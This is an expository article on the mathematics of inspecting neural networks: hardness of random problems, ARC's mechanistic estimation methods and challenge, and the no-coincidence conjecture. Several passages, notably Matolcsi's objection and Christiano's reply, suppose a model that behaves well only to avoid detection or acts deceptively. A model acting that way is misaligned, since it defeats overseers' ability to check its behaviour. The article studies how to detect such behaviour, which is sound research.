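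The activation function is a square wave. It gives the label $+1$ when the sum is between 0 and some number $\delta$, $-1$ when it is between $\delta$ and $2\delta$, then $+1$ again, and so on. If $\delta$ is very small, two settings that disagree on about half the weights agree on each label with probability about 1/2. With 1,000 weights and 900 data points, there are nearly $2^{2000}$ such pairs, and each has a probability of about $2^{-900}$ of colliding, meaning that the two settings agree on every label. About $2^{1100}$ pairs should therefore collide.

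Finding a collision may still be hard, because the collisions have an overlap gap, which blocks stable algorithms. Benedetti and colleagues compare groups of five collisions. For very small $\delta$ and pairs that disagree on half the weights, they calculate that the gap begins at $P/N\approx0.77$, while collisions exist until $P/N=2$. The example above has a ratio of 0.9, which is in the range they conjecture to be hard.

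They also ran experiments with a wider wave, $\delta=0.6$, and up to 32,000 weights. Their algorithm, a form of message passing that works well on related perceptron problems, found collisions only when $P/N$ was below about 0.15. As the ratio approached this value, the number of steps grew as a higher and higher power of $N$. The calculation with groups of five puts the barrier for this wave near 0.9. The experiment is consistent with that, since the barrier is only an upper limit on what stable algorithms can do, but a better algorithm might succeed between 0.15 and 0.9.

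The square wave is very different from the activation functions in ordinary networks. A ReLU's output never falls as the neuron's input grows, whereas the square wave switches the label back and forth. The gap remained when Benedetti and colleagues let the wave oscillate only near zero and then stay flat, so they concluded that frequent switching matters more than regular repetition.

Their conjecture also leaves out pairs of nearly identical weight settings. They propose excluding such pairs by passing the weights through an error-correcting code that keeps all allowed settings far apart. The resulting function needs a designer to choose both the code and the activation. It also resembles a function that Ajtai built from lattice problems. They note that lattice algorithms would break a similarly modified version of Ajtai's function, and an overlap gap does not rule out such algorithms.

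An inspector usually has one particular setting of the weights and wants to know what it does. That is a separate problem from finding a second setting with the same labels, so it could be easy even if collisions are hard to find.

### Packing features in random directions

Superposition leads to a random problem that is closer to the task of inspecting a trained network. Suppose a layer has $m$ neurons and stores $N$ features, with $N$ much larger than $m$. The columns of a matrix $A$ give the features' directions, and a list $x$ gives the strength of each feature on some input. The neurons' activity is then $Ax$. Because there are more features than neurons, many different lists produce the same activity. But if only a few features are active at once, it may still be possible to work out which ones.

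The restricted isometry property guarantees this. A matrix has the property for $s$ features, with tolerance $\delta$, if

$$(1-\delta)\|x\|^2\le\|Ax\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|x\|^2$$

for every list $x$ with at most $s$ entries that are not zero. In words, the matrix nearly preserves the length of every sparse list. Now take two lists with at most $s/2$ active features each. Their difference has at most $s$ nonzero entries, so the matrix cannot shrink it to nothing, and the two lists must produce different activity. If $\delta$ is small enough, efficient algorithms can recover the list from the activity.

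Random directions almost always have this property for $s$ up to a constant times $m/\log N$, but the known efficient methods can prove it for a particular matrix only for $s$ up to about $\sqrt m$. One simple method computes the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two directions (the absolute value of their dot product, if each has length 1). The property then holds with $\delta=(s-1)\mu$.

Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-Case Hardness of RIP Certification*, gave evidence that no efficient certifier can do much better on random matrices. Their result assumes that it is hard to detect an unusually dense group of points hidden in a random graph, a problem closely related to planted clique. Ding, Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2021), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, used low-degree polynomials to estimate the time required at about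 $N^{s^2/m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. As in the argument for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, they hide a violation in a random matrix so that low-degree tests cannot detect it.

These results describe what happens as $m$ grows, and the hard range widens slowly. With 10,000 neurons, a million random directions and $\delta=1/2$, a standard probability bound guarantees the property for about 14 active features, and the overlap method can certify it for about 8. With a million neurons and 100 million directions, the numbers are about 1,400 and 60. Even then, $s^2/m$ is only about 2, so the estimate by Ding and his co-authors would not rule out a certifier that takes roughly $N^2$ steps. This source of hardness may matter little at the width of present networks.

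Where the hardness does matter, it affects certification rather than recovery. If a network stored its features in random directions, an inspector who knew the directions could read off which features were active on almost any input, but could not prove that no sparse combination of features would be misleading. In a trained network, the inspector would first have to find the directions, and training may have arranged them in a way that a random draw would not.

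### Finding a bad input

At least one kind of bad input is easy to find in random networks. An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one but gets a different answer from the network. Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham showed in 2020 that gradient descent on the input finds adversarial examples when the network has far fewer hidden neurons than input dimensions. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Single Gradient Step Finds Adversarial Examples on Random Two-Layers Neural Networks* that one step is usually enough. Their theorem covers networks with more neurons than dimensions, as long as the number of neurons is not exponential in the dimension.

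A rough calculation shows why a single step is enough. Take a network with $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden neurons that computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

where each $a_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and the entries of $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The sign of $f(x)$ is the network's answer. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the output is typically about 0.7 in size, and so is the length of the gradient. Moving the input a distance $t$ along the gradient therefore changes the output by about $0.7t$, so a distance of 2 is usually enough to reverse the answer.

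With 10,000 input dimensions, the input has length 100, and the required change is 2% of that. The gradient stays useful over this distance because, in a wide network, the move shifts a typical neuron's input by about 0.02 standard deviations, so very few neurons switch on or off. A step of the same length in a random direction would change the output by only about 0.014.

A random network has adversarial examples near almost every input, so trying to certify that it has none is pointless. An inspector of a trained model usually worries about more specific behaviour, such as leaking a password in response to a particular input. A random network has no counterpart of such behaviour, and we can learn little about how hard it would be to find from flipping the sign of an output.

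### Estimating average behaviour from the weights

Estimating a random network's average output is also easy. The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has developed an alternative that doesn't run the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call such an estimate mechanistic because it is based on how the weights transform the distribution of inputs.

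The networks have $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each, with independent Gaussian weights of variance $2/n$. The inputs are also Gaussian. The algorithm receives one particular set of weights and has to estimate that network's average output over these inputs, so averaging over all possible weights would not help.

Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activity in each layer by a list of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order $K$ and proceeds as follows:

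1. Start with the input distribution. Its means are 0, its variances are 1, and all its other cumulants are 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through a layer of weights. This step introduces no new error. If the means are $\mu$ and the covariances are $\Sigma$, they become $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^\top$, and the higher orders follow the same pattern.
3. Pass them through the activation function. The algorithm approximates the function by a sum of polynomials suited to the Gaussian distribution, called Hermite polynomials, and calculates the new cumulants from the old ones.
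4. Repeat both steps for each layer. After the last layer of weights, the means are the estimate.

The calculation for the means is exact in the first hidden layer. Each neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance $\sigma^2$ of about 2, so its average ReLU output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.56. Later layers need approximations, but in a wide network each neuron's input remains nearly Gaussian because it is a sum of many terms with random weights.

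The third step needs care. If two neurons have Gaussian inputs $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, the covariance of their outputs is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)}a_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k,$$

where the numbers $a_k$ depend on the activation function $\phi$ and on each neuron's mean and variance. At width 256, two different neurons in the first layer have a covariance of around 0.125. The first term of the sum is then about 50 times the second, so a program can safely drop the later terms. For a neuron paired with itself, the "covariance" is its variance of 2. The first term gives 0.5, but the correct value is 0.68, and making the network wider doesn't reduce the error.

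Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the quantities that involve the same neuron more than once, using powers of the activation function. When $K$ is odd, they also track one summary number from the next order up. In experiments without these two corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

With the corrections, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, and each run takes $n^2$ operations, so the total is $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The best version of cumulant propagation stores the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form, which reduces the time to order $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ less than sampling. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function and a squared error no larger than about $1/n^2$. The guarantee is an average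 over random weights, so it can fail for rare choices of weights.

The measured gains depend strongly on depth. In ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of roughly 10 to 100. With eight, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, which would explain why the error grows with depth $L$ and shrinks with width $n$. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the present code often takes longer to run than sampling.

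The most striking results were for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often this happens in networks of width 256. With about as many operations as their method, cumulant propagation, sampling could test 5,695 inputs. Sampling is therefore useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, which will probably never occur in the sample. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it remained better than every other method they tried until the probability fell to roughly one in 50 million.

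This comes closer to what an inspector wants than an average does, but the rare events are mild. A neuron's input exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to push in the same direction, which a nearly Gaussian description captures well. A trained model might misbehave only when a few specific features occur together, and the low-order cumulants may not reflect such an event. The method also neither produces an input that causes the event nor proves the event impossible.

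Even for random weights, nobody knows how to make mechanistic estimates match sampling when the number of layers grows without bound, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking. Training causes a more basic problem because it can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The algorithm would need advice about which ones to track, perhaps updated at every training step. The group conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match sampling on any network, given such information about the network's origin.

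In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but a little less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest that this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stopped being random as it trained.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

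In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these estimates, with a prize pool of \$100,000. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program may use sampling, mechanistic methods or both. Its score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, or by one half if it used less than half the budget. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

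The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each, much deeper than those on which cumulant propagation had done well. The budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the strongest entries with published explanations relied on sampling. These entries did not choose inputs independently at random, and many used fixed sets of inputs that cover all directions unusually evenly. The survey is unofficial, and a participant compiled it with the help of a language model.

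One such entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), used the same inputs for every network and reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. This approach may be close to its limit. Another participant offered a proof that no fixed set of at most 66,048 inputs, averaged with positive weights, could do more than about 0.02% better than the set they used. The proof concerns an idealised network of infinite width. If the proof is right, any large further gain has to come from adapting the method to the individual network.

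Mechanistic methods improved during the contest. Team Puffi found a way to approximate the fourth-order cumulants with less computation, and reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with third-order cumulant propagation. The error was still about eight times that of a good sampling rule on the same networks. The team got a better score by combining mechanistic estimation with sampling. It estimated the activity at layer 9 from the weights, compared the estimate with the sampled activity, and used the difference to correct the samples' final average. In the team's tests, the correction lowered the error by about 18% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

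The second phase is more favourable to mechanistic methods. Its networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*), which cuts the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error formula conjectured by Wu and colleagues holds, a second-order method's error bound falls by a factor of 64. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early entry that gives three-quarters of the weight to an estimate from propagated covariances and one-quarter to sampling. The entry's reported score was 25% below the baseline. Entries close on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking will be based on networks that no contestant has seen.

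## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation that can be found

A random formula with enough clauses almost certainly has no solution, and chance alone explains this. Chance cannot explain why a trained network can predict text or recognise pictures, because a network with random weights almost never can. If something so unlikely always has a reason, then someone inspecting the trained weights has something to look for that a random formula lacks.

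The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed as a general principle that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He was trying to explain why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of $\pi$, for example, but hardly anyone doubts it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of them, there would have to be a reason, and it would be odd for that reason to have no effect on the first million digits.

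### The conjecture about reversible circuits

The principle is informal, so the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* offers a precise version for reversible circuits. A reversible circuit passes a string of bits through a series of gates, each of which has an inverse, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

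The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

1. For every circuit with property $P$, some $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit makes $V$ accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

Property $P$ plays the part of the outrageous coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all possible strings, each of these inputs has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

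$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=20$, the chance of having property $P$ is about one in $10^{455{,}000}$. The post suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For $n=20$, there are at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits, so chance alone should not produce even one with property $P$. But some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit and so turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The reason is obvious in this case, and the conjecture is that every circuit with property $P$ has a reason that fits in a short advice string.

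An earlier version of the conjecture used the property that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but a verifier could test that well enough without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an even earlier version about counting triangles in random graphs turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason.

### Why 99% and not 100%

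The advice does not have to prove that a circuit has property $P$. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only the middle $n$ bits affect whether an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in zeros. Each of their $2^n$ possible values has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does, and the circuit has property $P$, is about $1/e$, or 37%. The verifier has to accept every such circuit that has the property. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects that pointing out the unchanged bits is enough for acceptance, even though most of these circuits lack the property. Such circuits are rare among random circuits, so the second condition can still hold.

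A verifier that never accepted a circuit without property $P$ would be far more powerful, because it would give every unsatisfiable logical formula a short refutation that a computer can check quickly. Any ordinary circuit $D$ that reads $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1 can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The reversible circuit leaves everything unchanged if $D(x)=1$, and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$. If $z$ starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when $D(x)=1$, so the reversible circuit has property $P$ exactly when $D$ never outputs 1. If $D$ checks whether an assignment satisfies an unsatisfiable formula, the advice for the reversible circuit would be a short refutation of that formula.

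Complexity theorists write this as NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. Most of them think this equality is false, as do the researchers who proposed the conjecture. Those researchers think the 1% allowance makes a large difference, because 99% of random objects look random in ways that a verifier can use. For example, almost every long random string has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros. A verifier with the allowance can reject anything that looks random in every respect and accept anything with suspicious structure.

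Even so, many theoretical computer scientists believe the weaker conjecture is false too, according to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. They are unlikely to prove this, because the conjecture would be true if NP equalled coNP, so a disproof would also show that NP differs from coNP and hence that P differs from NP. The Alignment Research Center does not expect a proof of the conjecture either, because nothing seems to rule out a circuit that has property $P$ by chance.

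*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself:

1. If $V$ wrongly accepts a circuit $C$, the advice together with an input that violates property $P$ demonstrates the mistake. Deciding whether $V$ wrongly accepts $C$ is therefore a problem in NP.
2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks property $P$ is NP-complete. An efficient translation can therefore turn $C$ into another circuit, $f(C)$, which lacks the property exactly when $V$ wrongly accepts $C$.
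3. A new verifier demands acceptable advice for both $C$ and $f(C)$. If $C$ has the property, so does $f(C)$, and both pass. If $V$ wrongly accepts $C$, then $f(C)$ has to fool $V$ as well.

The extra assumption is that at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of these translated circuits fail to fool $V$. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, 22 rounds reduce the error from 1% to about 0.1%. The advice and the running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The assumption could fail, because translated circuits are not random and may share whatever feature fooled $V$ the first time. The post's author finds the assumption reasonable but still leans towards thinking the original conjecture is false.

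### Random networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks that would serve the same purpose. The estimate of $e^{-2^n}$ assumes that the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, which is not true of many random networks.

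Suppose that two inputs have correlation $k$ at some layer of a very wide random network, with the weights scaled so that the activity neither grows nor shrinks. After the next activation function $\sigma$ and layer of weights, their correlation is

$$\mathcal C(k)=\frac{a_0^2+a_1^2k+2a_2^2k^2+6a_3^2k^3+\cdots}{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number and the $a_j$ are the coefficients of $\sigma$ when written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first coefficient, $a_0$, is the average value of $\sigma(z)$. If it is not zero, then even uncorrelated inputs become correlated, because every input contributes the same constant to the next layer. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations shrink to zero exponentially fast with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and $a_0=0$. The theorem excludes inputs that are multiples of each other.

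The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not, because its output is never negative. Subtracting ReLU's average output, about 0.4, fixes this. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.61 after one ordinary ReLU layer and 0.43 after one shifted layer. Over many layers, the correlation rises towards 1 with ordinary ReLU and falls towards 0 with the shifted version, where it eventually shrinks by about 27% per layer.

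The proof relies on an approximation for wide networks, and making the outputs as independent as those of random reversible circuits might require an exponentially large width. Still, these networks are much closer than such circuits to the systems people want to inspect. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and a depth proportional to $\log n$. The property in their version is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made of $+1$s and $-1$s gives an output whose entries are all negative.

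As printed, however, this property is not rare. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average one of the $2^n$ inputs gives one. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input and therefore have the property. No verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the output entries would fix the statement, because a random network would then have the property with probability about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

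Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits. The second inference is weak because the conjecture covers every circuit or network with the property, including contrived ones. A single strange family without short reasons would refute it, even if gradient descent never produced a member of that family.

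### How good an explanation is

A reason can also exist without anyone being able to find it, as with the short refutations of random 3-SAT formulas. A program that searches for explanations needs a way to score them. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once one accepts it, both measured in bits, with lower totals being better.

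The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs "true" in all 256 possible cases. Its two halves feed into a final OR gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so pointing out that gate takes one bit and makes each of the 256 cases less surprising.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
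|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that each half computes the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true. The third row barely improves on the second, but the search needed it to reach the solution in the fourth. A search that kept only large improvements could have stopped too early.

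In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but the method does not require a proof. A proof about a large network has to bound every possible interaction between its parts, including accidental ones, and these bounds quickly become too loose to be useful. In a heuristic explanation, we assume that there is no further structure until somebody points some out, just as we assume that the digits of $\pi$ are evenly spread. Unlike a proof, the explanation can therefore be wrong because of structure that nobody has noticed.

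### Why explanations might be no harder to find than networks

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), Paul Christiano argued that finding an explanation of a model's behaviour might take no more work than finding the model. He hoped that explaining a model with 175 billion parameters would take at most 175 billion parameters, in which case a blind search for the explanation should take no longer than a blind search for the model. If training instead improves the model through small random changes, the explanation would need a correspondingly small change at each step. Christiano thought that an argument covering this kind of search could probably be extended to gradient descent.

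He then gave a reason to doubt that explanations are always so small. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But the explanation for some correlation between cells might be a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to write down, one for each cell. A blind search for 250 bits takes $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as long as one for 200 bits.

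Running the game is another way to find the pattern. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and gliders can cause a large correlation only if they often arise from random starting positions. A program that simulates random grids for as long as the model does should therefore find gliders too. Christiano's revised conjecture was that the computation needed to find an explanation is bounded by the computation needed to find the model and run it.

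He had no proof of the conjecture and called this step the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. He said only that the conjecture looked plausible and that nobody had found a clear counterexample. The glider argument also depends on the pattern being common. If a network misbehaves only on an input that almost never occurs, running the network for as long as it was trained may never reveal the cause.

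Christiano connected this question to whether a model that can predict the effects of both honest and deceptive actions can also distinguish between them. He thought that if nobody can efficiently find a test that separates the two, even with perfect labels, alignment would have a deeper problem than a lack of explanations. He had no strong argument for or against such a test existing in the worst case.

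### Matching sampling

In 2025, the group adopted a more concrete goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, which compares an explanation with what one could learn by running the network on random inputs. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a random context that determines which question is being asked about the network. The principle is that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant times the size of $\theta$, such that

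$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The estimator may take about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, and the right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. Without the context $c$, the explanation could contain the answer.

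The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term the post does not define formally. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern may count only those 100 inputs, so it returns $100/2^n$ for $n$-bit inputs. To do better, it needs an explanation of why the untested inputs should behave the same way.

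Under this version of the principle, a good explanation only has to exist. A second version, called "train and explain", also requires a procedure that finds one. For every training algorithm $T$, which turns random choices into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that receives the same random choices, runs for at most a constant multiple of $T$'s running time, and outputs the explanation $\pi$. The explanation grows as training adds structure to the weights. If $E$ takes as long as $T$, the total computation doubles, which the post describes as a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

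An outsider who receives only the finished weights would not have this record, so the principle could be true and the outsider's task could still be hard. The explanation also would not be a certificate. Suppose training tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is high by luck. $E$ can observe this and report it, but the estimator cannot efficiently check the report and has to rely on it. The guarantee holds only on average over contexts and training runs, so it permits occasional large errors.

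An estimator that only matches sampling is of little use for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$ and the estimator may take as long as a million runs of the network. The formula then allows an error of $10^{-12}$, so an estimator that always answered "zero" would pass. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a method that can match sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured ones. In its example, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. An estimator that knows this structure can measure the three probabilities separately with about three million samples and multiply them, whereas direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ samples.

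So far, the evidence for the principle comes mostly from random objects. Besides cumulant propagation, the group has a mechanistic method for estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. In 2025 it reported only partial progress on trained weights, for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes the output weights and leaves the first layer random.

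### Obstacles to the search

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. The center has drawn attention to his series of posts about the obstacles to them. He doubts the no-coincidence principle, and one of his possible counterexamples is the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with $+1$s and $-1$s, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their entries. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but the center could not find a simple argument for it.

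Matolcsi is more worried about facts that a network learns from the world. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events outside the network, and its weights contain no further reason. An explanation of the model has to take some such facts as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as a given fact about the training data, it will miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. Matolcsi did not see how to distinguish the facts that can be taken as given from those that need explaining.

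The search also has limited resources. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program rewarded for good explanations might use its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which has no role in the model's behaviour, and never reach the part that matters for safety. Models also use search engines and other software, so explaining their success would involve facts about more than the weights.

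If a company builds its new model on one that it trained years earlier, it is too late to construct the explanation alongside the original training, and the company might have to start from scratch. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan works at about zero. He said his former colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%.

Christiano, who announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC*, replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC no longer accepts unexplained facts about a network's own computation. If losing its queen makes a model 96.2% less likely to win a chess game against a given opponent, the estimator should be able to deduce that number from the weights more accurately than test games would measure it. Only facts about the data may go unexplained, and the method should prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves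 well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

Christiano also thinks the budget problem mostly disappears. A model with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of about the same size, which would help answer typical questions about the model. The explanation could leave out unimportant details because the estimator would work them out when needed. A similar problem remains in choosing which facts about the data to model. Christiano acknowledged that these changes make the programme look much more ambitious. They also shift most of the difficulty to an earlier step that nobody has completed for a deep trained network. Another of the group's researchers conceded that realistic applications cannot avoid the question of facts learned from data.

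### Finding short descriptions of random strings

Compression is one possible route to the matching sampling principle. The hope is that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also allow a shorter description of the weights. The explanation could then be a short program that quickly reconstructs the weights, and an estimator designed for random objects would work on that program. However, there is evidence that finding a string's shortest description is hard, even when nobody has hidden anything in the string.

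The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of an $n$-bit string, written $K^t$, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within $t(n)$ steps. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial $p$, every efficient algorithm computes $K^t$ incorrectly for at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings. The result holds for every polynomial time limit that is at least slightly above $n$ steps.

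The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity $K^t$ of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within time $t$. The instances of this problem are strings of coin tosses, with no solution planted in them. If one-way functions exist, computing $K^t$ is therefore a natural problem that is hard on average without a designer. In Pessiland, where some problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm could compute $K^t$ for nearly every string.

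The hardness is limited, though. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, so guessing that a random string's shortest description is as long as the string is almost always close. It is hard to find the exact length and to recognise the few strings that can be shortened.

Trained weights differ from these strings because someone with the training data can usually regenerate them from the training code and the recorded random choices, which together are far shorter than the weights. Running that description takes as long as the original training and does not explain why the network behaves as it does. The compression approach needs a description that rebuilds the weights quickly and exposes their structure. The Alignment Research Center considers it an open question whether a program could learn such a description during training.

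Later results cover other distributions but do not establish whether it is hard to tell if a trained network's weights have a short description. Liu and Pass (2023), in *One-way Functions and Hardness of (Probabilistic) Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied a variant in which the programs may use random bits. If this variant is hard on average for strings from some samplable distribution, it is also hard on average for uniformly random strings. Training is a samplable process, so hardness for trained weights would imply hardness for random strings. Hardness for random strings does not imply hardness for trained weights, because the output of a samplable process can be trivial to describe, as when the process always prints zeros.

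*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) describes a similar result for approximation. One-way functions exist if and only if, for some samplable distribution, Kolmogorov complexity with no time limit is hard to approximate well on average. Again, no one has shown that training produces such a distribution.

### What would settle the question

To show that surprising behaviour can lack a reason, a sceptic would need a family of circuits that have property $P$ but no short advice. Disguising a simple circuit would not be enough, because the original circuit and the steps of the disguise could serve as advice. It is also hard to know that a large circuit has the property without already having a reason. For $n=10$, a computer can check all the roughly one million relevant inputs, but for $n=100$ there are $2^{200}$. The sceptic would probably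 have to show that broad classes of verifiers fail, as researchers have done for methods of refuting random formulas, and then argue that training produces similar circuits.

The Alignment Research Center would need a procedure that explains trained networks using an amount of compute comparable to training. An early test is to explain a network trained on an exact task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, whose correct answers do not depend on facts about the world. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed if one method could explain several networks trained on different tasks of this kind, and that such a result would give him hope for more realistic cases.

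## What training selects: reachable functions and measured weights

Instances of the random problems are drawn at random, whereas gradient descent finds weights by following an error signal. Gradient descent cannot reach every function a network can compute, and it may favour unusual weight settings among the many that fit the training data. For either reason, results about typical random instances may not apply to trained networks.

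### Why the gradient cannot find a large parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that networks can compute but do not learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer needs only $k+1$ neurons to compute the parity of $k$ chosen input bits. If $k$ is large, gradient descent almost never finds the right weights.

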